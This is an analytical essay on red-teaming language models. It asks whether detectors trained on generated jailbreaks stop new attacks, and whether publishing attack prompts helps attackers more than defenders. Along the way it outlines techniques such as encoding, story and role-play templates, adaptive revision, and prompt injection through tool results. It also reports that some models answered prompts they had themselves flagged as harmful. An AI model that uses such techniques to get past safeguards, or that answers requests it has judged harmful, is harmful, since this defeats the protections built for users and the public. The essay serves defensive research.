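The balance is very different at Anthropic, because language models wrote the harmful examples from the rules. But in both projects, newly invented attacks were a small part of the training data, about 1% for HiveTraceGuard-Pro and under 2% for Anthropic's detectors, even counting the harmless texts written to go with them. The rest consisted of plain requests, attacks that used known techniques, and a great deal of harmless text.

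## Whether defences trained on generated attacks stop new ones

A red team and a blue team can easily measure progress on a shared corpus. The blue team trains on most of the prompts, the red team attacks with the rest, and the attack success rate falls. The lower rate predicts how well the system will resist real attackers only if their prompts resemble the corpus. Attackers have a reason to use different prompts, because they drop attacks that fail and try others.

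### Three ways to test a defence

Suppose a language model writes 100 short stories that hide a request for a forged sick note, and a blue team trains a detector on 80 of them. A red team could test the detector in three ways:

| Test | What the red team sends | In the sick-note example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | New prompts from the same source as the training data | The other 20 stories |
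| Unfamiliar attacks | Prompts from another source, or with another attack technique | The same request in a coded alphabet |
| Adaptive attacks | Prompts that the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds | A blocked story, changed until a version gets through |

Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the detector misses the attack prompt $x$ and 0 if it catches it. If $P$ is the source of the training prompts, $Q$ is another source and $A$ is the set of prompts an attacker can find in the time available, the three tests measure

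$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[m(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[m(x)], \qquad \max_{x \in A} m(x)$$

A low average over $P$ does not limit the average over $Q$ when the two sources produce different prompts. For example, a detector that had learned to flag any story with a doctor in it would catch all 20 remaining stories but miss every coded request.

The adaptive test measures a maximum, so a single missed prompt can determine the result. A detector that misses one prompt in 1,000 performs very well on average, but an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it. The size of $A$ depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and on how much the service reveals when it blocks an attempt.

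### Detectors on data they haven't seen

Most published results for detectors come from held-out prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how far such results overstate performance on unfamiliar data. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the internal activity of four open models. The usual test drew both training and test prompts from every dataset, while a stricter test left out each dataset in turn, training the probes on the others and testing them on the one left out.

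The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model that supplies the internal activity | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order on familiar datasets and 8.8% on unseen ones. Some of that increase may arise because the stricter test combines scores from separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Results for single datasets avoid this problem, but they vary widely. On six datasets with their own test prompts, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. The Llama probe detected only 42.8% of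 HarmBench's requests when it was trained without HarmBench. On another set of attacks, InjecAgent, it detected 98.9%, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

A detector can do well on familiar datasets by learning to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the stricter test (Fomin merged two of the 18) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source was enough to determine its label. A separate classifier could identify the source from Llama's internal activity 89% of the time. Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to such shortcuts, because switching off 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the result. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and none closed the gap.

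If a blue team generates all its attacks with one model and takes all its harmless messages from real chats, a detector trained on them can learn to tell the generator's style from ordinary users' writing. It will then pass a test on new attacks from the same generator even if it has learned nothing about harm.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a much larger drop. Young tested ten public detectors on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. Accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. But about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the new ones, so a detector that flagged almost nothing would also seem to get worse. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each detector caught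 in each set:

| Detector | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

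The drops for Qwen3Guard and the larger Granite model are real. LlamaGuard's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Young recommends choosing detectors by how little their performance drops on new prompts, but a detector that missed half the harmful prompts in both sets would rate well by that standard.

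The cause of the real drops is uncertain. The detectors may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder, because Young wrote them in professional language and expected it to work. Some of the new prompts may not need to be blocked. Many companies would want their chatbot to answer one of Young's examples, a question about which security measures protect against social engineering.

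### Specialised detectors and general models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised detectors with general chat models. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones cover 11 categories, with 30 prompts each. The researchers made more than 5,000 attack prompts from the plain ones, using three families of technique: changing the text itself, for example by encoding it; placing the request in a story or role-play template; and having an attacking model rewrite the request repeatedly.

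The researchers tested five specialised detectors. They also gave six general models a short instruction to label each prompt harmful or benign, with no further training. The table shows all five detectors and two of the general models.

| System | Attack prompts caught | Plain harmful prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
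| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns the wrong way round. The columns here follow its category-by-category results for plain prompts.)

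LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the disguised requests but almost none of the same kinds of request in plain words. It had learned what published jailbreaks look like, and it also did badly on encoded text, which looks different. All six general models scored higher than every specialised detector, and the best of those detectors, NeMo, runs on a general model, GPT-3.5.

The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to each detection rate and half to leaving plain harmless prompts alone:

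$$\text{BELLS} = \tfrac14 D_{\text{attack}} + \tfrac14 D_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac12 (1 - F)$$

A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5, so most of LLM Guard's 0.700 is credit for not flagging prompts. The score also leaves out harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, and a detector that reacts to style would do worst on those.

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that broad ability matters more for detecting misuse than specialised training or hand-written rules. Their paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. They recommend building detectors on strong general models, and regard Constitutional Classifiers, which they couldn't test, as a promising example.

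The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard and LLM Guard, which are meant to spot jailbreaks, not harmful subjects. The researchers reply that a real service has to stop both. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage, because it did the initial labelling of the prompts. The tests date from early 2025 and cover only single messages. They compare finished products, so they can't show whether generated training data caused the specialised detectors' failures.

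Models also answered some prompts that they had separately classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these studies let the attacker adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues did in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and their adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences that had looked stronger when tested against fixed sets of attacks.

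An experiment at OpenAI helps to explain why adaptation works. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of attempts against a GPT-5 model. The attacker succeeded on more tasks when it saw the result of each attempt before making the next than when its attempts were independent. The advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Developers respond by adapting the defence as well. They hold contests between teams, train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, or repeatedly attack a model, collect the failures and retrain it.

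### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon ran a contest of this kind between ten university teams from the United States and Europe. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest and the general method behind it. Five teams built attacking programs and five built defended coding assistants. An attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw, wrote malicious code or gave detailed help with a cyberattack.

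Every defending team started from the same coding model with 8 billion parameters. The teams could retrain it and add filters, but any additional models could total no more than 800 million parameters. This limit stopped a team from winning by placing a much larger model in front of the original. Attackers could use any open models. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, with up to five messages from each side. Of the 20,000 conversations, 19,683 finished.

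A program first scanned the assistant's code for security flaws. If it found none, three people with cybersecurity experience decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with something malicious. These reviewers often disagreed. In a table of 3,900 such judgements, 593 were in the attacker's favour, but only 224 of those were unanimous. The labels on the malicious conversations are therefore less reliable than a reader might assume from the size of the dataset.

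The scoring discouraged two easy ways to win. An attacker's success rate was multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, so repeating one trick paid badly. A defender's score depended on usefulness as well as safety:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of attacks resisted} \times \left(\frac{\text{usefulness}}{100}\right)^4$$

A defender that resisted 95% of attacks but kept only 90% of the original model's usefulness would score about 62, while one that resisted 80% of attacks and lost no usefulness would score 80.

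Between tournaments, the teams received the labelled conversations and revised their systems. The paper gives results for the first three:

| Tournament | Conversations with flawed code | Conversations with malicious help |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 12% |
| Second | 28% | 5% |
| Third | 21% | 4% |

Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in malicious help to better defences. They also report that attackers found flawed code easier to obtain and focused on it, which would reduce malicious help even if the defences had not improved. Flawed code was no rarer in the third tournament than in the first. Attackers' rankings changed a lot between tournaments, partly because defenders could train on successful attacks. If only the last tournament had counted, attackers would have had a reason to save their best ideas for it.

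To test the data, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, an older open model, on conversations in which the defender had behaved well. With 9,942 conversations free of flawed code, the model gave secure code on 86.01% of CyberSecEval's coding prompts, up 13.41 percentage points from 72.60%. The reported gain of 18.47% is relative to the starting rate. The share of insecure answers fell by about half. With 13,336 conversations free of malicious help, the model refused 73.90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 57.10%.

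These are useful gains on prompts from outside the tournaments, but the prompts were not completely independent of the contest. Amazon had used CyberSecEval's coding prompts as seeds for one of the contest's usefulness tests, and it gave the teams sample questions from those tests. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same amount of data made another way, so the gain could come from the competition or from almost any 10,000 examples of secure code. They also did not report whether the retrained model refused more harmless requests.

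The contest better supports using several teams. Conversations from different attacking teams differed more in meaning, on average, than conversations from the same team (0.321 against 0.290). The difference is modest, but each team had its own habits, such as preferring role-play or requests to modify existing code.

### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red replaces the teams with models. It mainly studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. In each round of training, the attacking model receives a goal and a place in a defending model's task where it may insert text. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one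 for resisting it and finishing the original task. Training then updates both models, so the attacker has to find new attacks once the defender has learned to resist the old ones.

OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against several defenders at once so that it wouldn't just learn one model's quirks. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5. It also succeeded more often than human contestants in scenarios from a 2025 contest that it hadn't trained on. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most attack-resistant model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

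### ReSI: attack, collect failures, retrain

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automated the choice of training method as well. Each round of their loop has three stages:

1. Three automated attack methods rewrite harmful requests from WildJailbreak's training data and send them to the model. The loop keeps the attacks that a judge, GPT-4o, gives the worst of five scores.
2. Short trials pair each source of attacks with each of several training methods. The two best pairs go forward.
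3. Full training runs follow, with adjustments if something goes wrong. A new version qualifies only if its attack success rate falls and if its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions stay within three points of the original model's. The safest qualifying version becomes the target for the next round.

The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if no version qualifies. The researchers ran it on four open models, then tested the results on other WildJailbreak prompts and on X-Teaming, an attack method the loop had not used. X-Teaming attacks through conversation and changes its approach based on the target's answers.

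| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, before and after | X-Teaming attacks that succeeded, before and after | Harmless requests fully answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
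| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

On average, the success rate fell by 97% for the familiar kind of attack, to about 1%, and by 63% for X-Teaming, the unfamiliar one, from 86.01% to 31.45%. Training on generated attacks therefore gave substantial protection against a method outside the loop, though X-Teaming still got a fully harmful answer to nearly a third of its requests. Its rate was higher partly because it could try up to ten plans for each request. All four models ended with lower rates than the four leading models tested for comparison.

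Several details make the gains less certain. GPT-4o selected the attacks, helped choose the winning versions and scored the final tests, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that it scores well. Only its worst score counted as a successful attack, although the second-worst also covers answers with prohibited content. Zheng and colleagues caution that single runs don't establish statistical significance, and that a further attack test, H-CoT, isn't independent evidence because they had used it to choose between versions.

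The reported results are from before the first round and after the last, so they don't show what a second or third round added. Safin-1's whole improvement came from one round.

### How far regeneration can go

Developers who favour repeated regeneration argue that a defence only has to keep up with new attacks. Real attacks do often seem to change gradually. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels instead of new human ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

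The method works because a slightly altered jailbreak still resembles the old ones, so the detector labels it correctly and learns the alteration. It fails on a completely new attack because the detector labels it harmless, and the next round of training treats that label as correct. The study assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

A generator rewarded for beating the current defence has to change its attacks when the old ones stop working, and GPT-Red succeeded in settings it hadn't trained on. A defence can also resist some attacks that its generator never produced, as the ReSI results show. The usual objection to regeneration, that a generator supplies only the kinds of attack it can already produce, is therefore too strong as stated.

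The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the people who set up the loop. They choose which harms count, what the attacker may change and which judge scores the attacks. The Nova contest allowed only English and computer code. GPT-Red could alter a single tool result or a limited set of files. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the attack that produced it never enters the training data, and more rounds won't correct that.

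A loop can also stop finding failures while the model still has weaknesses. Once few WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, ReSI measured progress on 50 H-CoT prompts. DeepSeek's final version gave no harmful answers on these prompts, so another round could hardly have shown an improvement, and the loop stopped. X-Teaming still broke that version on 37.74% of its requests.

A developer therefore needs a supply of attacks from outside the loop. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches it to known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed. Rival teams and paid attackers can also supply outside attacks. Each one tests resistance to unfamiliar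 attacks only until the developer trains on it. If ReSI's next version includes X-Teaming in its loop, the researchers will need a different attack to test that version.

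## Does publishing attack prompts help attackers more than defenders?

Published collections can supply developers with attacks from outside their own training loops, but attackers can read them too. The case for withholding an attack prompt, or anything else that helps people make attacks, has five premises:

1. The item gives attackers something they could not get cheaply elsewhere.
2. Some attackers would use it to do harm.
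3. Models stay vulnerable to it for long enough to matter.
4. Withholding the item keeps it from attackers.
5. The harm this prevents is greater than the loss to defenders and science.

The first four premises combine into a rough estimate of the harm that withholding prevents:

$$H = n\,(1-c)\,w\,h\,T$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who would misuse the item if they had it, and $c$ is the share of them who could easily get something as good elsewhere. Withholding stops a share $w$ of the rest, who would each have done harm $h$ per day on average, and $T$ is the number of days until a fix. The fifth premise holds if $H$ exceeds the loss to defenders and science.

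Nobody knows these numbers precisely. But because they are multiplied together, the case for withholding fails if one factor is close to zero, unless another is enormous. If a template gets forged sick notes from a model that a hundred public templates already break, $c$ is nearly 1 and withholding the template prevents almost nothing. If a template gets help with a nerve agent from a well-guarded model, $n$ might be only one or two, but $h$ could outweigh everything else.

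### The offence-defence balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to apply it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. The answer also depends on whether an effective fix exists and how easily it spreads to the systems at risk.

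Shevlane and Dafoe also objected that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) summarises the older debate. Supporters of full disclosure published software flaws to force companies to act, while supporters of responsible disclosure told the company privately, allowed time for a patch and then published. Both policies work best when a patch is possible. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can't assume the same of AI research.

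Jailbreaks are like software flaws in that one company is usually responsible for the model and can often block the attack. But the block may not remove the underlying weakness. *Do Anything Now* reports that changing a few words in old ChatGPT jailbreaks made many of them work again.

### What attackers gain

Researchers who publish attacks often answer the first premise by saying that attackers already have them. The ethics statement of *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use personas, describes jailbreaks as "freely available and widely distributed among jailbreaking communities". *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated attack generator, gives the similar justification that simpler automated methods are already widely available. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, many jailbreaks end up on social media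 because people can't find out where to report them.

A public jailbreak may no longer work, or may never have worked well. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes a 2024 test of 38 published jailbreaks, in which only two had meaningful success while leaving the model reasonably capable. The best-protected models are harder still to jailbreak. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026, testing of Anthropic's defences had for the first time found no universal jailbreak, although outside experts had broken an earlier version with considerable effort.

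FAR.AI's cost estimates give a rough idea of what a published template would be worth to an attacker. A template that worked only on Grok 4.5 would have saved an attacker with FAR.AI's software about $58, while one that worked on Claude Fable 5 would have saved more than $14,000. The first premise is therefore weak for old templates and poorly protected models, and much stronger for a new template that beats good safeguards.

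The second premise seems doubtful given who shares jailbreaks. Most of the people in the *Do Anything Now* collection were amateurs who posted once, and some jailbreaks made models give worse answers, which limits the damage anyone could do with them. But that limit is disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, and found that the models kept their capabilities.

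Typical users may pose little risk, but one unusual user could cause the worst harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore judges each possible release by its worst realistic harm instead of the harm its makers expect. Used alone, this standard would justify withholding almost anything, because someone can imagine a terrible use for most information. MLCommons narrows it by asking, among other things, whether attackers are held back by a lack of information or a lack of materials. A template that explains how to make a weapon matters less if the hard part is getting the ingredients.

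### Hosted models and public weights

The third premise depends mostly on where the model runs. The developer of a hosted model keeps it on its own servers, so it can retrain the model, update a detector or close an attacker's account. Changes to the model or detector reach every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. On this view, publishing helps defenders because the company learns about the problem.

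Publishing an attack prompt informs attackers and defenders at the same time, and the attackers may act first. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security company Rapid7 on widely exploited software flaws. Attackers used more than half of those flaws within a day of disclosure. If a researcher warns the model's developer privately and waits for a fix before publishing, the prompt is much less useful to attackers.

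Once a model's weights are public, its developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old copies, so attackers can keep using a version with a known weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) add that closed models typically rely on defences outside the model, while open-weight models have to rely mainly on safeguards inside it. Companies that run an open-weight model for their customers can still put a detector in front of it, and published attacks help them train one, but the detector doesn't stop a criminal who runs the same model at home.

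*David vs. Goliath* (2026) includes full attack transcripts only for open-weight models and omits all text that worked against commercial services still in use. This can make sense under the formula, even though attacks on open-weight models might seem to need more care. With an open-weight model, $T$ is long but $c$ is close to 1, because someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. With a hosted model, $T$ may be short, but attackers have fewer alternatives.

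The policy works only if attacks on open-weight models don't transfer to hosted ones, but the attacks in *Jailbreak Distillation* did transfer. Before publishing their transcripts, researchers would therefore need to try them on current hosted models.

Newer models may also become less vulnerable to old attacks without developers fixing each one. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that newer models in the same family were less vulnerable. That reduces the risk of publishing, but the improvement isn't automatic, since an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

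### Rebuilding attacks from published papers

Withholding a prompt achieves little if a reader can reconstruct it from the paper. Two systems from 2026 turn published papers into runnable tests, so they provide evidence on whether attacks are "already public" and whether withholding works.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. The agents could use the original code for 22 and had only the paper for the other 8. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned papers into reusable descriptions of their methods, from which a language model wrote the tests. It compared the results for six methods with the original results.

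| | Jailbreak Foundry | Paper2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks compared with the original papers | 30 | 6 |
| Average difference in success rate, in percentage points | +0.26 | −0.22 |
| Range of differences | −16 to +20 | −34 to +37.5 |
| Average size of the difference, in either direction | 5.7 | 16.7 |

The average differences in the second row make both systems look more accurate than they are. In Paper2Skill, one method did far better than its paper had reported and another did far worse, so the errors cancelled out. Wu and colleagues ran each method once, and they caution that close averages don't show that the rebuilt methods are equivalent to the originals. Jailbreak Foundry came closer to the reported results on individual attacks.

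An attacker cares more about whether the attack works than about accuracy. The eight attacks that Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt without code succeeded 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% in the original papers. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The gain ranged from about 5 to 49 percentage points and was largest for complicated methods. These results probably exaggerate the value of code, since the researchers chose some of the attacks for having rebuilt versions that outperformed the originals by the most. Even so, withholding code makes some attacks less effective, though a determined reader can still learn the method from a detailed paper.

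Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone has therefore widened. Someone who couldn't have programmed an attack from its description can now have an AI agent do it, so a detailed description is closer to a working attack than it was in 2020. To keep a method from attackers, its inventors would have to withhold parts of the description as well as the code, but other scientists need those parts too.

Neither study shows that withholding the description would fail, because both started from published papers. Paper2Skill provides a limited test of what happens when the system gets less text. The researchers supplied different parts of nine papers, tested the results on GPT-4o and counted successes:

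| Text supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end | 60.6% |
| A summary of those excerpts | 53.9% |
| The best paragraph about the method | 42.8% |
| An excerpt of the same total length from the beginning only | 33.3% |
| One background paragraph | 32.2% |

The tests worked less often when the system had less information about the method, which supports withholding details. But almost a third still succeeded when the system had only a background paragraph. The researchers don't report a test in which the system received no paper, so much of that success may have come from what the model that wrote the prompts already knew.

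How much published methods already help attackers also depends on the target model. Wu and colleagues built tests from 30 papers and ran them on three models from 2026. The success rate was 90.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. An automatic classifier judged the answers. The researchers give no success rate for plain requests, so the figures don't show how much the attacks added. One more published attack would make little difference to someone targeting DeepSeek's model. Most attempts on Claude failed, so a new method that worked reliably on it would help an attacker more.

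On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks had an average success rate of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. An attacker who tried them all would soon find the most successful one. The "already public" objection was therefore stronger for GPT-5.1 than the average suggests, at least for the AdvBench requests that Fang and colleagues used. Many of those requests are less dangerous than requests about weapons.

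Both groups acknowledge that their systems could make misuse easier by reducing the work of running known attacks. The systems also reduce the work engineers have to do to test a defence against those attacks.

### What defenders and science lose

Advocates of openness mainly dispute the fifth premise. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a set of red-teaming tools, argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. That goes too far, since AI companies and government testers would still build their own, but universities, small companies and volunteers would lose far more.

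If attack prompts were withheld, defenders would lose the ability to replicate results. In Jailbreak Foundry's comparison, attacks rebuilt without code looked about 20 points weaker than the same attacks rebuilt with it. A new defence tested against the weaker versions would seem more effective than it is, so withholding can give defenders false confidence even if it never stops an attacker.

Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that 36% provided no usable code. About half did not discuss ethics, and none reported warning the affected company before publication. Many of the papers tested models that are no longer state of the art, which may explain some of the missing warnings. But a paper that describes an attack without warning anyone or releasing the code gives attackers a head start while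 other defenders rebuild the code.

Outsiders also need access to a set of attack prompts to check its quality. Because AdvBench's prompts were public, Golchin and Wetter could show that it was full of near-duplicates and telltale phrases. If a company reports a low attack success rate on a private set, outsiders can't tell whether the set has the same faults.

Defenders can also use published attack prompts as training data. A small team may lack the computing power to generate and test its own attacks, so it depends on public collections, as JavelinGuard's developers partly did. Lent and colleagues found that 97% of the papers they reviewed included English, so developers who work in other languages may have to translate English data, as the HiveTraceGuard-Pro team did.

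They also reject security through obscurity, the policy of protecting a system by hiding its weaknesses. Computer security researchers have largely abandoned it because secrets are hard to keep and give a false sense of safety. This is a good argument against secrecy as a permanent defence, but a weaker one against a short delay while a company fixes a known attack.

Rando gives the main reason to think science would lose less from withholding prompts than supporters of openness suggest. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) compares jailbreak research to work on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which computer vision researchers competed for small gains in accuracy. Rando argues that too many papers take a known weakness and report a slightly higher success rate, often with a new variation on role-play. Researchers still test robustness with one of the original automated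 attacks rather than its slightly improved successors.

Rando contrasts jailbreak research with research on buffer overflows, a type of software flaw in which a program writes more data than the space it has set aside. After an early paper explained how to exploit the flaw, the important later work introduced fundamentally different exploits or defences, and the field did not produce hundreds of papers on minor variations. By the same standard, a jailbreak paper is worth writing if it reveals a new kind of vulnerability.

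Rando's argument is about which research to do, not what to publish, but it bears on the fifth premise. If a paper's only new result is a small gain from rewording a known attack, defenders learn little from its exact prompts, but attackers may still be able to use them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* similarly argues that even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. A minor variation could be worth publishing as training data, but its developers could supply that data without presenting it as a scientific advance.

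Researchers can also publish what they learned from an attack without publishing the prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026) names the general kinds of framing that worked but leaves out the exact prompts, on the grounds that they could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Withholding prompts is reasonable when the finding is that a known kind of framing still works, but harder to defend when the result depends on exact wording, because other researchers can't check it without the prompts. Sharing them with a restricted group could allow some checking.

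Publishing test prompts can also hurt defenders, because the prompts can end up in models' training data and make test results less reliable. MLCommons adds that if the judge that grades responses is public, developers can adjust their models to satisfy it. Researchers could therefore publish training prompts and keep some test prompts private.

### Six things a researcher could publish

Research projects usually produce several items, and the five premises can hold for some and not others. MLCommons suggests asking whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

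| Item | What attackers gain | What defenders and researchers gain | Case for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of harmful requests | Very little, since anyone can write one | A shared test and plain examples for detectors | Weak, unless the requests contain specialist knowledge |
| Finished attack prompts | Ready-made attacks | Replication and training examples | Strong while they work on well-guarded models, weak afterwards |
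| Template | A disguise for any request | A way to test a whole kind of failure | Strongest for an unfixed universal jailbreak |
| Generation prompt | New attacks after the old ones fail | New tests and training data | Depends on how hard it is to write another |
| Working generator | New attacks with less skill and effort | Automated testing and exact replication | Strong if it beats well-guarded models |
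| Table of which models fail | A choice of target, but no attack | A basis for choosing models and pressure on developers | Usually weak |

Harmful requests are usually easy to write, but specialist ones can themselves be informative. A novice who reads a question about the exact missing step in making a weapon learns which step matters. FAR.AI needed outside experts to review requests of this kind, so the first premise is more plausible for specialist requests than for a request to forge a sick note.

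Publishing finished prompts can accidentally reveal the template behind them. If a researcher has put 50 requests into the same story, a reader can compare any two prompts and see which part stays the same, so withholding the template achieves nothing. The prompts are safer to release if a model wrote each one separately, or if they no longer work.

Templates need the least skill to use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that all 28 of its jailbreaks apply a template, some with an encoding, and that none needs a language model to construct it. A template like this almost removes the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone, because a person who understands nothing about the attack can still insert a request. But a developer who receives the template can test it on many requests and learn much more than from a single transcript.

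A working prompt generator includes instructions and the code, models and checks that make them effective. Jailbreak Foundry's comparison gives some idea of what a reader gains from having working code instead of a description. If the generator also revises failed attacks, a fix that stops its current prompts may not stop later ones.

A table of failing models contains no attack, and an attacker can often get the same information with a few trial prompts. The table also helps customers avoid weak models and gives developers a reason to improve them. It becomes more useful to attackers if it identifies a specific weakness for which a public attack template already exists. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, because a fix prompted by publication can't reach every copy. Published results can't be taken back, and MLCommons treats every such release as irreversible.

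A research group could also publish the failed attacks and harmless look-alikes that blue teams need, and withhold the attacks that still work. The main risk is that a clever reader might work out how to repair some of the failed attacks.

### Why generation prompts differ from their outputs

Someone with a generation prompt can keep producing new attacks, unlike someone with only a fixed list. Suppose 10% of the attacks it generates succeed against a model, and a fix reduces this to 0.1%. If someone had published 100 successful attacks, only about one would be likely to work after the fix. A person with the generation prompt would need about 1,000 attempts per success instead of 10. The extra attempts are a real obstacle, particularly if the service closes accounts after repeated attacks, but a program can automate them.

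The owner of a generation prompt can also change it. If a developer learns to block attacks set in hospitals, the owner can generate a new batch with a different setting. In the formula, the fix shortens $T$ for the published list but may barely shorten it for the generation prompt.

A single prompt can generate an unlimited number of attacks, but their variety is limited because generators tend to repeat themselves. If all the attacks from one prompt share a weakness, a detector trained on a sample may catch most of the rest.

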